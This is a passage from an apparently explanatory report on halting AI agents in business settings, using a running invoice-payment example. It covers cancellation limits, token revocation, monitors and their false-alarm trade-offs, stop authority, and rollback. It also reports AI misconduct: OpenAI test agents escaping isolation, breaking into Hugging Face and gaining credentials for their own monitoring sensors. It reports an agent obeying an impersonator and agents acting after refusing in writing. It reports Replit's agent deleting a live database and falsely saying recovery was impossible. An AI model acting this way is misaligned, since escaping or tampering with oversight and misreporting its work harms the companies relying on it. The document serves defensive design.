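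Zhu and Wang explain why no single confirmation proves that a stop is complete. A cancellation notice shows only that some system has received the request or tried to act on it. A process exit shows only that one program has ended, and a token revocation shows only that one token no longer works. In a case they describe, a company has all three confirmations, but the action still happens because a queue had already accepted the job and a worker on another system picks it up.

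Two common standards have this limitation built in. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Under both, cancelling a task is a request that the other system follows as far as it can. Zhu and Wang consider that a sensible design, since some remote work is already irreversible, but it means that a reply of "cancelled" is not enough to confirm that the work has stopped.

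They also ran a small test without real outside services. In three runs, the controller cancelled the task or withdrew its authority, but an already scheduled action still went through. In four others, the receiving system also had a fence, which rejected the late action each time, including after a restart and when an outdated process tried again. The number of runs is tiny, but the mechanism is simple enough that the result is believable.

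The design reports one of three results: all the old authority is closed off, some of it is still active, or the state is unknown. It never treats a missing reply as success. The invoice company could adopt this rule without the accompanying mathematics. If the bank did not answer a request to hold a batch, the company would record the batch as unresolved and someone would phone the bank.

### Credentials that outlive the stop

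Revoking credentials works on any agent, whatever its model, and reaches copies of the agent that use the same login. But it can take effect late, because many services issue an access token that stays valid for a set period and check only whether that period has ended. If another copy of the invoice agent had a token with an hour left and continued at the usual rate, it could make 54 more payments, five or six of them wrong. With five minutes left, it would make four or five, with fewer than one wrong on average.

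Short-lived tokens therefore limit the damage from an incomplete stop. A company can go further by requiring a controlling program to keep renewing the agent's access. If the renewals stop, the access ends, even when nobody can reach the agent. Perez describes proposals for processors that would likewise run only with regularly renewed permission. However, a failure in the renewal system also halts correct work. The invoice company could probably accept that, since most invoices can wait an hour, but a hospital might not.

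An agent may also have used its token to obtain others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for bringing agents under private law, calls for cascading revocation, in which withdrawing one grant of authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. The company then doesn't have to find each credential separately. This works only if every service recognises the link between the credentials, and it doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted.

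### Stopping groups of agents

When several agents are involved, the company has to decide which ones to stop. If it stops too few, a sub-agent could, for example, keep paying invoices. Stopping too many halts work unrelated to the fault, and the company may then hesitate to use the stop next time.

Shared agents make this difficult. Suppose the invoice agent and a payroll agent both use a third agent that converts currencies. Stopping everything connected to the invoice agent would also delay salaries, but if the converter keeps running, it might continue to process the invoice agent's jobs. Zhu and Wang propose recording whose authority each job runs on. The converter may continue only if the payroll agent's own authorisation covers the work and the system has explicitly switched the work to that authorisation. Jobs that rest on the invoice agent's authority end.

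Companies need to prepare for a stop by giving each run an identifier that passes to every sub-agent, credential and queued job it creates, so that a single order can reach them all. Without it, staff have to reconstruct the connections from logs while the agents are still working. Many companies would struggle with this, since most respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had discovered agents they did not know about.

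Agents can also be connected in ways nobody planned. Perez describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 with about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. They exchanged messages through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

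This was a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, which is far removed from paying invoices, but it still matters for the design of a stop. Perez notes that the list of six sites omitted one place to halt the agents, the channel through which they communicated. A company with many agents would benefit from knowing which files, mailboxes and message boards they can all write to, and from being able to make those read-only.

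### Slow down, pause, isolate or terminate

A full stop is often more than the situation requires. Graduated responses let a company react to a weak sign of trouble without giving up all the agent's work. The deployer has to decide in advance how serious a fault must be to trigger each response.

Operators can slow the agent down when they have only a vague suspicion that something is wrong, particularly if each action is small. If the harness limits the invoice agent to six unreviewed payments an hour, the expected loss falls from 5,400 euros an hour to 600, and someone has time to investigate. The limit has to apply to payments, because a limit on tool calls would achieve little if a single call could pay a hundred invoices.

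A pause gives someone time to settle a doubt, but some frameworks repeat part of the work when they resume. Khan found that LangChain's software, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step had already paid one invoice before asking for approval of the next, it pays the first invoice again. Three other frameworks in the tests, from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI, avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. With LangChain's software, the developer can put each payment in a separate step or have the payment software refuse an invoice number that it has already paid.

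Isolation cuts the invoice agent off from the bank but lets it keep preparing payments for a person to check. Investigators can also see whether it still chooses wrong accounts, which helps them find the cause. Isolation has to block indirect routes to the bank as well. If the agent can still send email, it may ask someone in finance to make the payment by hand, and that person may well do so.

Termination is appropriate if an attacker may have control, if the fault may lie in what the agent has stored, or if nobody can explain what is happening and the agent's actions are hard to reverse. But it is also the response most likely to leave work half done, such as a payment that has left the bank but does not appear in the ledger.

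When an agent drafts letters, a company can reasonably start with the mildest response and work upwards, since people can correct a few more bad drafts. When an agent may be misdirecting payments, the company should start with the strictest response, because each payment may be impossible to recover. The invoice company should cut the agent off from the bank as soon as it has good reason to suspect wrong account numbers, save the logs, end the run, and relax the restrictions once it understands the fault. If the suspicion proves wrong, some suppliers receive their money a few hours late.

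### What products offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of stop functions in finished products. It records the features of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have none, although they work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent and three platforms for business processes (HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). The published totals leave the other six in neither group.

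The researchers relied on public documents and the developers' replies and did not test the agents, so they may have missed undocumented stops, and some of the documented ones may not work. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Products have also changed since the end of 2025, so the list is a better guide to what a buyer should ask than to what a particular product can do today. Khan's tests are newer and show more directly whether a stop works, but they cover frameworks for developers, not finished products.

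How precisely a stop can be targeted matters as much as whether one exists. Staufer and colleagues report that some business platforms only let companies stop all agents or withdraw the agent from use altogether. If the invoice company also used such a platform for customer support, stopping the payments could mean stopping support too, and whoever had to decide might wait for more evidence while the payments continued.

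Business platforms also start many agents automatically. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, can start one when a customer record changes, so ending a single run would not prevent the next. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, offer no easy way to intervene between the user's request and the end of the agent's run.

Companies can build a stop outside the agent by controlling its access. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, offers a product that registers agents, issues them short-lived tokens and includes a "kill switch". It also detects some unregistered agents by monitoring when employees grant them access through a browser their employer manages. An agent that gets its credentials another way could escape this detection.

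In its announcement, Okta promises that a function called Universal Logout can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens across the company. On a support page, however, Okta explains that the product currently has no automated kill switch and that unusual behaviour does not trigger a shutdown. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. The two pages may describe different functions or stages of development. A customer who had read only the announcement might disable the agent's record and believe that the agent had been stopped.

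Other suppliers place the control in hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA has published a design called Sentry, which monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the computer on which they run. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. That would put the stop out of the agent's reach, as required, and make it far faster than any person. Sentry would not help the invoice company, however, because its agent never leaves its boundary. The faulty payments go through the permitted tool to accounts that look valid, so someone or something has to recognise that they are wrong before the agent can be stopped.

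## Deciding what triggers a stop and who may order it

Suppose the invoice company's stop takes five minutes to work. The agent has been misdirecting payments for 90 minutes when a clerk notices that two account numbers are wrong. The clerk is not allowed to stop the agent, and needs another 25 minutes to reach the finance manager and explain the evidence. The time to stop, measured from the first faulty action until no further faulty action takes effect, is two hours. At 5.4 wrong payments an hour, that costs 10,800 euros.

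A faster switch would save at most 450 euros, the cost of the five minutes the stop takes. The delay before anyone notices the fault costs 8,100 euros, and the delay before the manager decides costs another 2,250. An automatic pause after ten minutes would reduce the loss to 900 euros, but only with a trigger that detects the fault that early.

### Perez's four dimensions

Perez analyses a stop along four dimensions. The table applies them to an escalator, the simplest case Perez discusses, and to the invoice agent.

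| Dimension | What it asks | Escalator | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people interrupt, and how? | The motor, with a button | The harness, the bank connection and several other places |
| Interruption authority | Who may order the stop? | Anyone present | Only the finance manager |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence justifies it? | An accident that everyone can see | Nobody has defined it |
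| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of the clerk, the engineer and the unpaid supplier, each of whom knows a part |

A single bystander can see danger on an escalator, judge it and press the stop button, but at the invoice company these abilities are divided among several people. The clerk has the evidence, the manager has the authority to order a stop, and an engineer may be the only person who can carry it out.

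A working stop often goes unused. Of the 972 incidents in which Perez found that no stop was used, 340 had one available. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was available, so the share is uncertain. Alarms can also fail if people misread them. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed several pressure alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

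### Signs that justify a halt

A trigger is the sign or threshold that justifies a halt. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the technology consultant Sultan Meghji argues that most institutions have never defined what abnormal behaviour by an agent looks like, so nobody would use the switch until the damage was done. (The 72% in the headline combines two answers. Only 34% of the bankers surveyed named kill switches as the area where they were least prepared.)

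Companies can set several kinds of trigger, and most of them would miss the fault in the running example.

| Trigger | Possible threshold for the invoice agent | On the day of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or action rate | More than 80 payments in an hour | No alarm, because the agent sends its usual 54 |
| Unusual tool use | Any attempt to change a supplier's record | No alarm, because the agent uses only the payment tool |
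| Error count | Two payments in an hour to an account that differs from the one on file | An alarm within minutes |
| Complaints | Two suppliers in a week who report a missing payment | An alarm days or weeks later |
| Drift | A risky sequence, such as reading contracts and then emailing an outsider | No alarm, because each payment follows the normal sequence |

Rates are the easiest to monitor, because the harness already handles every tool call and can count them. They are most useful against runaway automation. According to American Banker, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old test program in 2012. The program had no limit on its trading speed, and the firm lost $440 million within 45 minutes. The loss averaged almost $10 million a minute, so even a quick human decision would have been expensive.

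Unusual tool use includes both actions the task does not call for and repetition. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a detector that fires when an agent stays in the same state for five or more consecutive steps. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that corrects agents while they work, intervenes only on direct evidence, such as a loop, an unexpected destructive action, or a departure from the user's intent that a language model has confirmed. This reduces needless interruptions, but it means the system cannot act on a vague suspicion.

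An error count is only as reliable as its source. The agent's own reports are a poor source, because an agent that misreads an account number will record the payment as correct. Bank rejections or comparisons with the supplier file are better sources.

Complaints arrive late because a supplier may not notice a missing payment until the invoice is overdue. They can still reveal faults that no internal check would find, such as an error in the supplier file. But a company that uses a vendor's agent may never hear about the complaints. Elaine Duffus, a compliance specialist at Wolters Kluwer, raises this problem in American Banker for banks whose debt collectors send AI-generated messages, and asks whether the collectors must pass complaints on to the bank.

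### Drift over many small steps

Some failures result from a series of actions that each look acceptable. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent reads customer records, saves them in a working file and emails the result, which still contains raw customer data. Checking each step separately would probably not have flagged any of the three.

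The monitor tracks three things: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether someone can reverse its actions. The first two can rise during a run but never fall. Fixed rules convert these three values into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

Dhodapkar and Pishori then counted how often agents in recorded runs moved from one level to another, which gave a table of single-step probabilities, P. The probability of going from level i to a violation within h steps is the entry for i and "violated" in P<sup>h</sup>, the product of h copies of the table. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next level depends only on the present one. After each action the agent proposes, the monitor looks up the probability of a violation and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold.

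From the "mild" level, the probability of a violation within five steps was 85% in research and communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and software repair. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type of task.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and worked on 40 simulated tasks in 357 runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 runs to estimate the probabilities and 72 to test the monitor. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that contained a violation (94.7%), an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, and 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 83% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

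The type of task alone may explain much of the monitor's success. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 other runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the outset, without watching the agent, would have done about as well as the monitor. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

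The definition of a violation is also crude. The monitor registers that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but does not check the email's contents, so an agent that had properly removed the personal details would still count as a violator. The monitor would also miss the invoice fault, because a payment to the wrong account involves the same tool and the same kind of data as a correct one.

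Predicting a violation is useful only if a person or system can then prevent it. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested predictions on recorded runs, while *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) also tests the intervention. Its monitor estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps and intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. This lowered violation rates in all three test environments without significantly harming the agents' performance.

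Monitoring is still needed after an agent refuses a request in writing. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents on several models refused a malicious request in writing, then began to inspect files and in some cases made changes. The refusal did not stop the agent's loop. A harness could treat a refusal as a trigger and end the run.

### False alarms and late stops

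About half of the test runs in *SafetyDrift* contained a violation, but serious faults are much rarer in ordinary work. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 118 false alarms for roughly one real alarm. Staff would soon ignore it, as reviewers do when they get too many approval requests.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* measures this trade-off in records of a coding agent, with frequent returns to earlier states as the warning sign. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. A company can therefore use the strict threshold to halt an agent automatically and the looser one to alert a person. The same thresholds may not work for other agents, because the method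 triggered too often on two other sets of records.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) lets the developer set an error budget that controls how the monitor trades needless interventions against missed faults. In a test with a small coding agent, the monitor reduced the text the model processed by about a third, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%. That rate may be acceptable for coding, where a wasted run does little harm, but it could be far too high for an agent that handles customers' money.

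The right threshold also depends on the intervention the alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, finds that the value of the same alarm can vary with the intervention that follows it. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the burden of intervening, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms in the final test, because leaving the robot alone was the least burdensome policy. A sensitive alarm is easier to justify when the response is mild, such as a short pause.

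A few more invented figures show the trade-off for the invoice agent. Suppose separate software compares each unreviewed payment with the supplier file just after it leaves. One correct payment in 200 also shows a mismatch, because the supplier has changed banks and the file is out of date. A false pause costs 200 euros in staff time and late payments, the company works 250 days a year, and it never recovers misdirected money. The last column shows how often a real fault must occur for the automatic pause to cost less than the two-hour human response.

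| The agent pauses after | Average time from the first wrong payment | False pauses | Real faults needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | Almost none | Nearly three a day | About one a month |
| Two within an hour | 11 minutes | About one every two days | Two or three a year |
| Three within an hour | 22 minutes | One every two to three weeks | One every two to three years |

The second rule roughly matches the ten-minute pause that costs 900 euros. The third loses about 1,000 euros more per fault but saves roughly 20,000 euros a year through fewer false pauses, so it is the better choice if the agent fails fewer than about 20 times a year. The stricter approval rule described earlier, which checks each payment against the supplier file before it goes out, would prevent this loss altogether, so triggers matter most for faults that no such check covers.

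### Warnings before the July 2026 intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had set off alarms weeks earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

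OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response. It had the evidence, people on duty and the means to end its own test, but the staff judged the evidence insufficient. A rule written in advance, such as "pause any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission", would have spared them from weighing the evidence under pressure.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The tests ran with certain safeguards disabled to measure the models' full abilities. A company that switches off monitoring for a test therefore loses the triggers for a stop when an agent may behave most unusually.

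Hugging Face had far less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model picked out real signs of trouble from the company's security data, and several of these together revealed the intrusion. The company could halt the activity without knowing whose agents were responsible, because unauthorised access is reason enough to act. The invoice company can likewise pause payments before it knows why the account numbers are wrong.

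The intruding agents moved through several Hugging Face systems over a weekend. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) dates about 17,600 logged actions to 9–13 July, though the first of them occurred on another company's system. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches an employee within minutes, any day of the week.

An agent may also be able to interfere with the data used to trigger a stop. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. The trigger data therefore needs the same protection from the agent as the stop mechanism.

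### Automatic pause or human decision

An automatic stop is fast and applies the same threshold at any hour. However, it reacts only to what someone thought to measure, and it cannot distinguish a fault from an unusual but legitimate event, such as the company paying a backlog of invoices. A person can check by phoning a supplier or asking a colleague, but needs time and may be reluctant to act. Perez cites aviation research in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it.

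Perez points out that the safest arrangement is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person. If the invoice agent keeps running while the manager deliberates for 25 minutes, the company loses 2,250 euros. If the agent has already paused payments, the same 25 minutes delay about 22 payments, nearly all of which can go out later that day.

This works because a short halt in payments does little harm. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause an explosion or a toxic release. Meghji warns in American Banker that taking an AI system offline during payments or fraud screening, with nothing to replace it, is itself an operational incident. If the invoice agent also screened incoming payments for fraud, the company would need a fallback for that screening before it could safely automate the pause.

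### A right for everyone or for a few

Giving everyone the right to stop a machine makes a quick response possible, but people do not always use that right. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 in which an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The two accidents may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that people need to know that the decision to stop a machine is theirs.

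Letting anyone order a stop also makes misuse more likely. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Modern trains limit the harm by having the alarm apply the brakes only when the train is at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides where the train can stop safely.

Employers at California oil refineries must allow any employee to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and must authorise the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. This division of authority makes sense where a badly executed stop is dangerous, since the person who notices the hazard may not know how to shut down the unit.

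The invoice agent is more like the escalator. A pause is safe, and a clerk can recognise the fault by comparing account numbers, without understanding the software. Everyone in finance should therefore be able to pause payments. In the example, this would remove the 25-minute wait and save 2,250 euros. Misuse is less likely than on a train, because the system records who pressed the button. The greater risk is that a junior clerk will not press it for fear of being wrong, so the company should state that it will not penalise anyone for a mistaken pause made in good faith.

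Ending the run, revoking credentials and restarting the agent can have consequences that a clerk does not foresee, so these powers belong with a few trained people. At least one of them must be reachable whenever the agent is working. Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, tells American Banker that banks need a rehearsed plan that names the trigger, the fallback and who has the authority.

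The plan also has to cover cases where no one responds. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who heard a warning charge explode on the track had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat its absence as a danger signal. The invoice company could likewise keep the pause in force if the manager does not answer.

People outside the company may know about a fault before anyone inside does. The company cannot let a supplier who phones about a missing payment halt the agent directly, but it can require whoever takes the call to check the account number at once and pause payments if it is wrong.

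### Verifying who gives the order

The agent mentioned earlier that obeyed a stranger posing as its owner was part of an experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and files. One researcher changed a display name to match the owner's. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent saw that the permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, accepted the name and tone as proof of identity, and obeyed.

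Impersonation was not always necessary. Another researcher, with a genuine privacy complaint, pressed an agent until it agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users. The owner reversed this with one message. A third researcher persuaded an agent to follow a shared document that outsiders could edit, and later used the document to get the agent to try to shut down other agents.

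These individual cases show that an agent's judgement of who is speaking can change from one conversation to the next. They come from tests designed to find weaknesses, so they do not show how often agents obey strangers. Shapira and colleagues point out that giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID would help on a single chat platform, but that agents working across several platforms need cryptographic authentication or multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

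The identity check should be stricter for orders that could do more harm if an impostor gave them. If an impostor pauses the invoice agent, about 54 payments an hour go out late. If an impostor restarts it during a fault, the company loses another 5,400 euros an hour, and more if the impostor is also the thief. An ordinary company login may therefore be enough for a pause, while a restart should require a second proof of identity. Requiring a security key for a pause could delay it, and if a manager spends ten minutes looking for the key, another 900 euros goes to the wrong accounts.

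## Limiting and reversing damage after a stop

When the invoice company stops its agent, the bank already has 30 payments that no clerk has reviewed. About three of them, worth 3,000 euros, will still go to the wrong accounts unless someone recalls them. Stopping the agent can also cause new damage.

### How a halt can do harm

An agent may pay an invoice in two steps, first sending the payment and then marking the invoice as paid. If it is stopped between the two, the money has left but the ledger still lists the invoice as open, and whoever takes over the work may pay it again. If the agent marked the invoice as paid first, the ledger would show a payment that the supplier never received.

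A halt can also make the company miss payment deadlines. A five-hour halt delays 270 payments that would normally go out without approval. Most suppliers will hardly notice, but a late tax payment can bring a penalty, and the company can lose prompt-payment discounts on some invoices.

Stopping the agent may also leave a check undone. If the agent screened incoming payments for fraud, the company would have to either accept payments unscreened or hold them all.

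### A safe state for a business process

A business process is in a safe state when nothing the agent started can do further harm and every unfinished item has either a known status or someone responsible for determining it. To reach this state, staff first list everything the agent had started, using the harness's log and the records of the systems the agent worked in. They then complete each item, cancel it or record it as unresolved. For example, if the bank confirms a payment that is missing from the ledger, someone adds the entry.

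Unresolved items are dangerous because the natural response is to try again, which can repeat an action that already went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, let an outside system carry out an action and then suppressed the confirmation. With two small open models, simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models also repeated it often, at 66% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

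An idempotency key is a label that prevents duplicate actions by letting the receiving system recognise and ignore repeated requests. Sah and colleagues tested models on 12 tasks, only three of which initially involved a system that checked these keys. The commercial models recovered in 33% of the runs they could complete without a fault. When the team added the check to every system, recovery rose to 97%, with no duplicates.

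The key does not help if a fault interrupts an action with several parts. In four tasks of this kind, no run recovered with either plain retries or keys. When the agent inspected the system before retrying, 26% of runs recovered, all in one task, where it could see which part already existed and continue from there. Staff who take over from a halted agent likewise need to see how far it got and be able to repair what it left.

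### Which actions can be undone

The simplest division is between actions the company can roll back, those that need a compensating action, and those that are final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) refines this into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | It looks up a supplier |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | It changes a draft payment list that nobody has used |
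| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | It books an expense to the wrong department, and a second entry corrects this |
| Hard to recover | Help from other people or an outside process, or open-ended effort | It pays the wrong account |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | It emails a confidential contract to a stranger |

A company can fully undo an AI system's action only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must not need anyone else's help, and nobody outside the company may have seen or acted on the changed state. A misdirected payment fails the second condition because the bank, and often the recipient, must cooperate. A misdirected email fails the third if the recipient has already read it, even if it is then deleted.

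Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, because one figure counts tools and the other counts actions. Waghmare and Sufi's ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI assistance, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a class that is harder to reverse. A company should therefore classify its own tools and, when in doubt, choose the class that is harder to reverse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the classification part of the access rules, which require explicit authorisation for any action whose effects nobody can compensate for.

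### Checkpoints, delays and logs

A checkpoint is a saved state that the company can restore. Restoring it removes the changes the agent has made since, but it can also remove everyone else's. If the invoice company restored last night's ledger, for example, it would lose the customer payments that staff had entered during the day. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A procedure that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out.

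Restoring the agent to an earlier point can also make it repeat actions, because it has no record of what it did after that point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research that demonstrated double payments after such a restore. The repeated request may differ slightly from the first, causing the receiving system to treat it as new. For invoices, the duplicate check should therefore use details that stay the same, such as the supplier and invoice number, and the record of completed payments should be stored outside the agent.

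A delay before release avoids much of this repair work. In the earlier example, the agent sent 108 unreviewed payments in the two hours between the first wrong payment and the stop. If the payment software had held each one for three hours, all 108 would still have been in the queue, and the company could have cancelled the 11 or so wrong ones without involving the bank. However, every correct payment would also leave three hours later. The delay works only if the agent cannot release the queue itself, and it does not help with a fault that the company discovers only when a supplier complains two weeks later.

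To offset actions that have already taken effect, the company needs a transaction log that records each action and the details required to offset it. Compensating actions normally run in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if the agent added a new account to a supplier's record, sent a payment to it and marked the invoice as paid, staff reopen the invoice, recall the payment and then remove the account. They remove the account last because they need its details to recall the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once, because one agent's rollback may affect actions that another has built on.

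### Two systems that give agents an undo function

There is still little research on undoing agents' work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud software. Before each attempt, the system saves the current state. It then records every change in a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. Afterwards it calculates the severity of the remaining fault as

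μ = w<sub>1</sub>A + w<sub>2</sub>V + w<sub>3</sub>L,

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. If μ is higher than before the attempt, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the changes and the repair agent can try something else. Each attempt may contain at most 20 commands.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system repaired 9 of 13 faults when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It repaired three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs apparently made the next attempt harder unless the system first removed their effects. The sample is small, and an artificial weakness in eight problems from a second test helped the system, because restarting the failing component made the faults disappear.

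A repair is guaranteed not to make matters worse only if every undo works exactly and no other agent makes changes at the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore block actions that have no undo or replace them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup area when the agent tries to delete it. This rule would prevent the invoice agent from making any payments. The severity score would not help either, because a payment to the wrong account triggers no technical alert.

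*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies on compensating actions instead. In RAC, ordinary software logs each tool call. After a failure it retries, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, offsets the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With this software and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent succeeded in two of three runs. With the software and the more capable GPT-5.4, it failed all three. Without the software, it failed all three runs on each model. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they give no reason to expect a better model to make rollback dependable.

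The developer can supply the software's compensating actions, or a language model can find them, as in this test. If the software finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is dangerous for a payment tool, and the rule in *STRATUS* is much safer. The invoice company should itself write down the compensating action for each tool, including who can carry it out and how long it remains possible.

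### Deleted databases and the backups behind them

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a site for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then incorrectly reported that recovery was impossible.

In posts from that time, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent said it had destroyed all versions of the database and that rollback could not restore them. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts the agent was wrong. Anyone who had believed it might have given up on data that still existed. An agent's statement about whether recovery is possible is no more reliable than its other output, so someone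 should check the backup system or ask its supplier.

Replit's agent could reach the live data because development and production were not separate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating them automatically. The Stack quotes him as also pointing to backups with a "one-click restore".

According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default. The user can choose to include the development database, but restoring the production database is a separate procedure. Someone who presses the rollback button after a deletion could therefore get the program back without its data. Restoring a scheduled backup replaces the live data with the older version, and Replit warns that customers need its support staff to get the newer data back. Before restoring anything, the company should save a copy of the damaged database, which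 may contain good records made since the last backup.

A few days after the Replit case, Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, came across another in which Google's Gemini CLI coding agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. The same protection applies to one person's files as to a production database. The backup should belong to an account whose credentials neither the agent nor its harness holds, so that a command that deletes the original cannot also delete the copy.

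Commercial products now offer this kind of recovery for agents. IT Brew (2026) describes a "rewind" function from the security company Rubrik that can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Devvret Rishi, Rubrik's head of AI, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. The invoice company could restore its ledger from a backup, but that would not return money the agent had already sent.

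### Recovering the 30 payments

The company has to act before the bank completes the payments. How much it can recover depends on the bank's procedures, the type of payment and how quickly someone calls. The steps are:

1. Ask the bank to hold all 30 payments. Finding the wrong ones first would take an hour by hand, at two minutes each, and the bank might complete them in the meantime.
2. Obtain the bank's own list, with the status of each payment. The agent's log shows what it requested, and only the bank can confirm what it carried out.
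3. Compare each account number with the invoice and with a copy of the supplier file that the agent could not edit. Three errors is only an average, so someone has to check all 30.
4. Cancel the wrong payments that the bank has not completed, and release the correct ones.
5. Request a recall of any wrong payment that has gone through, and contact the recipient. If another supplier received the money, it may agree to deduct the amount from its next invoice.
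6. Pay the right suppliers, using the invoice numbers to prevent duplicates. The company still owes them this money even if the recall fails.
7. Correct the ledger with new entries that offset the wrong ones, and keep the original entries as a record.

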